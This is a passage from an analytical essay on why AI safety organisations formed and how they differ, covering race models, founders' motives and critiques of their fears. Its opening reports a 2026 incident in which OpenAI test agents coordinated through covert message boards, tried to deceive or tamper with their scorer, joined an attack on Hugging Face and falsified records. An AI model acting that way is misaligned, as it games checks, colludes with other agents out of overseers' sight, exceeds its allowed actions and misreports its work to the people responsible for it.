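The largest case so far happened in July 2026 and led OpenAI to pause some of its training. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on a test of hacking skill. Faults in the test made some tasks impossible, and agents with those tasks looked for ways to pass anyway. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages and sent more than 70,000 messages and files.

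Within hours the agents could produce the expected answer to any of the tasks. They did not rely on it because they believed the automated scorer would also read the record of their work and reject an answer obtained by cheating. They spent several days working on ways to deceive or tamper with the scorer, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the scorer worked. METR understands that OpenAI had never put the check in place, so the agents could have passed with the answers they had on the first evening.

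This is reward hacking on a much larger scale than the boat in the lagoon, but a desire for points does not explain all of it. Some agents risked failing their own tasks, or ended their runs early, to gather information for the others, which an agent that cared only about its own score would not do. Training seems to have given them some broader tendency that nobody had asked for in this form, such as persistence at getting tasks to pass or a readiness to help other agents.

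The agents' written reasoning also bears on the argument between Barnett and MIRI. Agents recognised that the attack was outside their assigned tasks but joined it anyway, so they understood at least that much of what OpenAI wanted and still acted against it. MIRI's distinction between knowing and caring is therefore real for agents under pressure to pass a test.

The incident fits the idea of deceptive alignment less well. Greenblatt (2026), summarising an investigation he worked on, reports that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. They had falsified some of the record in more than 7 per cent of the transcripts, but the examples the investigators saw were small and easy to notice. The agents were trying to fool a scoring program, and the investigators found no long-term plan against humanity. The incident was also too coordinated to be a hot mess. Hundreds of agents divided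 up the work, with a single agent handing out many of the assignments, and pursued one aim for days, even though that aim rested on a mistake about the scorer.

For the investigation, three people spent six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI tools, which they describe as often unreliable, to read about 1,300 very long transcripts. OpenAI chose which dates they could examine and could remove non-public information, though METR says nothing important to its conclusions was missing except where its report notes otherwise. The transcripts came only from agents that had used the message board. If OpenAI started at least 20,000 agents, these were at most 6 per cent of the total, and the rest may have behaved quite differently. The reasons an agent wrote down may also not fully explain its behaviour.

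The investigators did not establish where the tendency came from. Greenblatt notes that, by OpenAI's account, agents had been using unsanctioned message boards during training since May, which the investigation did not cover. If cheating together raised their scores, training may have reinforced it. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent investigators to find out whether particular training runs rewarded such behaviour, and whether a developer's planned fixes would remove the cause. Without such checks, a company might close the route its agents used in July but continue training them to look for another.

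## Where the organisations agree and differ, and how much their fears explain

In May 2023 Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, the heads of their companies, signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, a one-sentence declaration that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, like preventing pandemics and nuclear war. Other signatories included Shane Legg, Ilya Sutskever, two co-founders of Musk's AI company, xAI, and Mustafa Suleyman, who by then ran another competitor, Inflection AI.

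They could all sign because the sentence leaves out what they disagreed about. Someone who wants a worldwide ban on AGI can sign it, and so can someone who thinks his own company must build AGI first. It also gives no odds. Lila Ibrahim, another signatory, said that anything more precise than "not zero" would be a guess (Royle, 2026, *Google DeepMind chief AI officer warns the odds of AI wiping out*). Amodei puts the chance that the future goes "really, really badly" at 25 per cent. Risks of one in a thousand and one in four might both deserve global priority, but they hardly justify the same plan.

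### Similar fears, opposite plans

| Organisation | Feared outcome | Expected builder | Chosen means | Binding structure | Later change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singularity Institute, later MIRI | An AI with the wrong goal kills everyone | Itself at first, then any careless developer | Build a Friendly AI; later, mathematical research | Nonprofit status; a rule keeping research private by default | Campaigns for an international halt |
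| Future of Humanity Institute | Extinction or a permanently ruined future, from AI or anything else | Companies and governments | Academic research and advice | Oxford's rules, which it did not choose | Closed in 2024; Bostrom now warns against long delay |
| DeepMind | Disaster from a race or from careless developers | Itself, ideally without rivals | Build AGI under outside oversight | Conditions on its sale to Google | Never got a lasting outside board; now makes Google's main models |
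| OpenAI | One company, probably Google, controls AGI | DeepMind | Build a rival and spread the benefits | Nonprofit control, a cap on profits and the Charter | Stopped publishing most of its research; removed the cap |
| Anthropic | Developers lose control of AI, or people misuse it | Less careful competitors | Build leading models, study them and set an example | The Long-Term Benefit Trust and a promise to pause | Withdrew the promise; proposes limits on pace |

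The founders agreed that AGI might arrive within decades, that it could end badly for everyone, and that preparation would improve the odds. Yet MIRI now wants governments to stop anyone from building superintelligence, while DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic compete to make the most powerful models.

The organisations disagree about four things: how likely failure is by default, how fast AI will improve, whether anyone can solve alignment in time, and who will build AGI if they don't. MIRI and Anthropic differ mainly on the likelihood of failure and whether alignment can be solved in time. Yudkowsky expects a single attempt at a problem nobody understands, while Amodei expects researchers to learn from each new model. If Amodei came to think failure was as likely as Yudkowsky does, Anthropic's strategy would make no sense, as the company more or less conceded when it described its pessimistic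 scenario.

DeepMind and OpenAI at first disagreed mainly about who should own AGI, rather than about alignment. Hassabis thought one careful project would be safest, but Musk and Altman thought that his project, inside Google, was the danger.

The belief about rivals combines two claims that people often treat as one. The first is that somebody else will build AGI if a careful group holds back, and the second is that nobody can stop them. MIRI and Anthropic both accept the first. Altman believed both claims in 2015, and anyone who does has a reason to build AGI too. Someone who accepts only the first, and thinks governments could stop rivals, has a reason to ask for a treaty.

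### Whether one more careful company helps

Suppose, hypothetically, that the existing companies' AGI would end in disaster with probability 0.5, and a more careful newcomer's with probability 0.3. The newcomer has a 0.3 chance of finishing first. If it enters, the total risk is

0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.44,

which is 0.06 lower than before. But a new competitor also gives everyone a reason to hurry. If the extra competition adds more than 0.06 to the risk from whoever wins, the careful newcomer has made the world more dangerous.

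The newcomer reduces the risk by its chance of winning multiplied by how much safer it is than the others, which is 0.3 × 0.2, or 0.06. The reduction is small because the newcomer usually loses, so a founder who reasons this way will want a better chance of winning, and that takes money. The 0.2 is also the founder's own estimate of how much more careful he is. If his AI is actually as dangerous as everyone else's, his entry doesn't reduce the risk at all.

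*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how competition changes how much care teams take. The Future of Humanity Institute published it, and Carl Shulman worked on it while he was a research fellow at MIRI, the former Singularity Institute.

In the model, *n* teams race to build the first AI. Each has an ability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest ability minus safety wins, and its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. The teams' enmity, *e*, ranges from 0, where they don't mind who succeeds, to 1, where they consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

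Suppose no team knows how able anyone is, itself included. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning rather than losing is worth *s* × *e* to it. But it had a 1/*n* chance of winning anyway, and in that case its AI is now more dangerous by ε. The gain and the loss balance when *s* = μ/(*en*), so the risk of disaster is

1 − μ/(*en*),

or zero if μ is at least *en*. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no team can do better by changing its own choice alone.

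If μ = 1 and *e* = 1, the teams are fully hostile and cutting corners can make up for any lack of ability. With two teams, the risk is then 50 per cent, the same as for the existing companies in the hypothetical case. A third team raises it to 67 per cent. That increase of 17 percentage points is almost three times the reduction in risk that the careful newcomer was supposed to bring.

This example assumes that the third team is no more careful than the others, which is unfair to the newcomer. But in this model, being more careful makes a team slower. If two rivals stay at a safety of 0.5 and the newcomer chooses 0.7, its chance of winning drops from one in three to about 17 per cent. It then lowers the total risk by only about 0.03, even if its arrival doesn't make the rivals less careful.

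The results depend heavily on μ, which nobody has measured. When μ is 3 or above, meaning that ability matters much more than cutting corners, three fully hostile teams are safe. Less enmity also makes teams safer, and when μ is 1, halving the enmity between two teams eliminates the risk.

Surprisingly, information increases the risk. For two fully hostile teams, the risk rises from 50 to 67 per cent when each knows its own abilities, and stays at 67 if they also know each other's. A company that publishes its test results may therefore make its competitors less careful.

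Armstrong and colleagues advised teams to build trust and, where possible, merge. Instead, within eight years of their paper, DeepMind had two new competitors, OpenAI and Anthropic.

Both calculations leave out time, although a new company may bring AGI closer and leave fewer years for safety research. They also leave out what a careful company might teach its competitors, which is most of Anthropic's case for existing. An AI that perfectly obeys a would-be dictator counts as a success in both, although the race model allows for the possibility that his rivals dislike the result. Neither calculation includes the option of calling off the race, as MIRI now wants governments to do.

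### Did the fear come before the decision?

Founders can easily describe a decision afterwards as a response to danger. Fear is more likely to have shaped the decision if they expressed it privately beforehand, gave up money or control because of it, and kept their commitment under pressure.

OpenAI's choice to begin as a nonprofit is the one best documented in private correspondence, because a lawsuit made the emails public. Altman wrote to Musk about keeping AGI out of Google's hands more than six months before the launch, when they had nothing to sell. The choice also cost the early staff money. According to the *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, Facebook's AI laboratory had made Wojciech Zaremba, one of the founding researchers, a verbal offer of about $1.25 million a year. OpenAI paid its founding team $275,000 plus shares in YC's start-ups, worth roughly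 another $260,000 at Brockman's valuation. The nonprofit still controls the company but has given up its claim to the largest profits.

Legg's thesis shows that DeepMind's founders feared AI before they had a company. It is harder to say what they gave up for the conditions they set when selling it. They turned down more money from Facebook. They also turned down Musk, who tried to buy DeepMind in early 2014, "allegedly to safeguard it for humanity", according to a passage by Mallaby quoted in a review of *The Infinity Machine*. But Google had the computers they needed, so a founder who cared only about research might well have chosen it too. The conditions did not survive, although the years spent on Project Mario suggest that the founders had meant them.

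Amodei co-wrote a paper on AI accidents seven years before Anthropic promised to pause, though outsiders have seen few of the founders' private messages. Anthropic spent money on safeguards to satisfy its policy, but it withdrew the promise before it ever had to pause. The training delay it announced in November 2026 is better evidence of sincerity because no rule required it, but the delay was short.

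MIRI's rule of keeping research private hurt its reputation and deprived it of useful criticism, and made little sense for anyone who didn't fear capabilities research. Its staff largely kept to the rule even when the programme failed and they had almost no results to show. Secrecy also spared them some embarrassment, so it was not purely a sacrifice.

The Future of Humanity Institute's decision to study AI without building any is the weakest evidence of how much fear shaped these organisations. Bostrom had published his case for reducing existential risk before he had an institute, but publishing arguments is part of a philosopher's job. He also gave up little by not building AI, because he had no obvious way to build it. The institute kept to this decision until it closed.

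A broken commitment doesn't show whether the founders ever meant it, because an owner or a competitor may have made it too hard to keep. Fears that people recorded before they had a company are harder to dismiss. These fears explain why the founders began and what they worried about better than they explain what happened once billions of dollars were involved.

### Money, curiosity and rivalry

Bostrom once asked Geoffrey Hinton why he did AI research if he thought political systems would use AI to terrorise people. Hinton said he could give the usual arguments, but "the truth is that the prospect of discovery is too sweet." Hinton founded none of these organisations, but the prospect of discovery probably motivated some of the people who did. According to the same review of Mallaby's book, Hassabis wants to surpass Newton and Einstein in understanding reality.

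Money was also a motive. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Juicy details from Greg Brockman’s deposition* (2026) reports that Brockman admitted becoming a billionaire was a secondary motive for his work at OpenAI, and that "it definitely mattered". He testified in May 2026 that his stake was worth almost $30 billion, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s Lawyer Pushes OpenAI’s Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion* (2026).

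Brockman's private notes are harder to interpret. He wrote that he could not say he was committed to the nonprofit, because that would be a lie. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Are diary entries of Greg Brockman for OpenAI Elon Musk's best evidence* (2026) quotes the judge's pretrial view that such notes could suggest an intention to deceive Musk. OpenAI replied in *The truth Elon left out* (2026) that Musk had cherry-picked the journal. The notes do show that by late 2017 Brockman was less committed to the nonprofit than he had led Musk to believe.

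Rivalry explains much of what Musk did. He wanted to buy DeepMind, and after it turned him down he helped start a competitor, OpenAI. He later founded another, xAI. Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026) reports that his suit asked for $150 billion to go to a charitable trust rather than to him. But he also asked the court to undo OpenAI's for-profit structure, which would have badly damaged a competitor.

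These motives explain better than fear does why there are several companies instead of one, but they don't explain the structures the founders chose. People who wanted only to get rich would hardly have started a nonprofit or let trustees with no shares elect most of their directors.

### Fear as marketing

Some critics think company leaders talk about extinction to make their products look powerful. A writer in Undark said that "doomsaying is great marketing." Popular Science's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same hype* quotes the media theorist Douglas Rushkoff, who thought the signatories of the 2023 statement were "essentially saying 'hold me back!'" Dan Hendrycks, who directed the centre that published it, compared the signatories to the atomic scientists who warned about their own invention. He said people should neglect neither present nor future harms.

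Kayser-Bril (2026) argues in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* that AI companies avoid regulation by drawing attention to harm they might do later, and away from discrimination and deepfakes. Tobacco companies avoided it by asking for more research into the harm they were already doing. He points out that Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the language of the extinction statement in September 2023, and some months later pushed to weaken much of the EU's AI law. The sequence is suggestive, but he has no direct evidence that the companies planned it or that the warnings changed her mind.

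Leaders of the largest technology companies have tended to play down fears of AI, which counts against the idea that fear helps sell it. *Is the AI Doomsday Narrative the Product of a Big Tech Conspiracy?*, an essay from late 2024 by the journalist behind the newsletter Obsolete, gives several examples. Satya Nadella of Microsoft was "not at all worried" about AGI arriving, and Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which sells most of the chips, compared AI to a microwave oven. In 2014 Mark Zuckerberg invited Musk to a meeting to persuade him to stop frightening people. Even Altman, who had been so alarmed in 2015, thought by November 2023 that "it's going to be great".

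A commenter on the essay argued that Altman's change of tone also fits the cynical explanation. He could have used fear to attract money and staff while OpenAI needed them, then dropped it when regulation became the bigger threat to profits. That is possible. A laboratory recruiting idealists in 2015 gained more from talk of extinction than Microsoft did, so the large companies' silence doesn't show that the small laboratories were sincere.

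But the marketing theory can't explain where the fear came from. Yudkowsky was writing about AGI well before any of the three companies existed, as a LessWrong post on AI executives and hype points out. The warnings have also become poor marketing. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that people outside the laboratories increasingly hear them as they would if Boeing's head of safety said the next generation of aircraft had a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a ban on superintelligence.

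Yudkowsky and Soares answer the question *Isn't this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders to increase status and raise investment?* on their book's website, arguing that the motives of chief executives don't affect how a smart machine would behave. They are right, and for the same reason, a chief executive's sincere fear doesn't prove that there is a danger.

### Fear as ideology

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist known for work on bias in AI, and the philosopher Émile P. Torres attribute the pursuit of AGI to a set of overlapping movements. In a 2024 paper, they named these movements TESCREAL, an acronym for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, Rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Several of them look forward to enhanced humans, superhuman machines and a civilisation spread across space.

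*The TESCREAL Bundle*, a summary from Gebru's research institute, DAIR, traces the values of people building AGI to twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics. Gebru and Torres argue that the eugenicists' prejudices remain widespread among these people, whose systems harm marginalised groups and concentrate power. The two also say that talk of "safety" helps AGI builders avoid accountability. In *TESCREAL*, Torres connects the argument to the race between DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic.

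The links are real. Yudkowsky and Sandberg both took part in the Extropians' discussions, and DeepMind's founders found their first big investor through Yudkowsky's circle. The critique also explains why people who dreaded superintelligence wanted it so badly, which fear can't explain. They expected something close to paradise if it went well.

Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, replies that Torres confuses shared assumptions with shared beliefs. Republicans and Democrats both assume that citizens should choose their leaders by voting, but they don't share an ideology. Gebru and Torres put Yudkowsky, who wants to stop AI research, in the same bundle as the investor Marc Andreessen, who thinks that delaying it leads to deaths. Brennan thinks the real disagreement is about facts. People who think AI might kill everyone within thirty years will worry about it more than about climate change,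 whatever their philosophy.

Brennan is right that a label covering both men can't explain why one wants a ban and the other wants speed. But philosophy matters more than Brennan allows, because Bostrom's verdict on a long delay depends on whether he counts everyone who might ever live or only people alive now.

Where an idea came from also doesn't show whether it is true. The critics have a stronger case when they ask who gets to decide. *Whose Safety?* (2026), a paper on anti-Blackness and AI safety, objects that companies' safety frameworks come from "internal design rather than democratic deliberation or community consultation". That fairly describes the Responsible Scaling Policy, which Anthropic wrote, revised and weakened on its own authority.

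### A community that trains its own experts

Ahmed and colleagues' *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* examines how people who share these fears form and maintain a community. It covers online forums, careers advice, forecasts of AI progress, research papers and prize competitions. The same network supplies the arguments, evidence and jobs, and donors such as Sam Bankman-Fried helped it grow quickly in 2022.

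A student might read *Superintelligence*, decide to work on the dangers of AI, and take a job building language models. DeepMind and Anthropic recruited people in much this way, so fear of AI has helped to staff the companies that build it.

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) uses the study to warn about intellectual monoculture in a small community that relies heavily on trust and reputation and has unusual influence over policy. Agreement among a hundred researchers who learned the same arguments on the same forum is much weaker evidence than a hundred independent judgements. The paper proposes requiring researchers to share their work publicly so outsiders can challenge it, the reverse of MIRI's rule.

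Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* says that these researchers escaped academia's "baggage" by working outside universities, but perhaps lost "some of its strengths". In their defence, most universities showed little interest when the researchers started, and the one institute that tried working inside Oxford did not survive there. Ahmed and colleagues describe how the community produces and spreads its beliefs, but their account does not establish whether those beliefs are correct.
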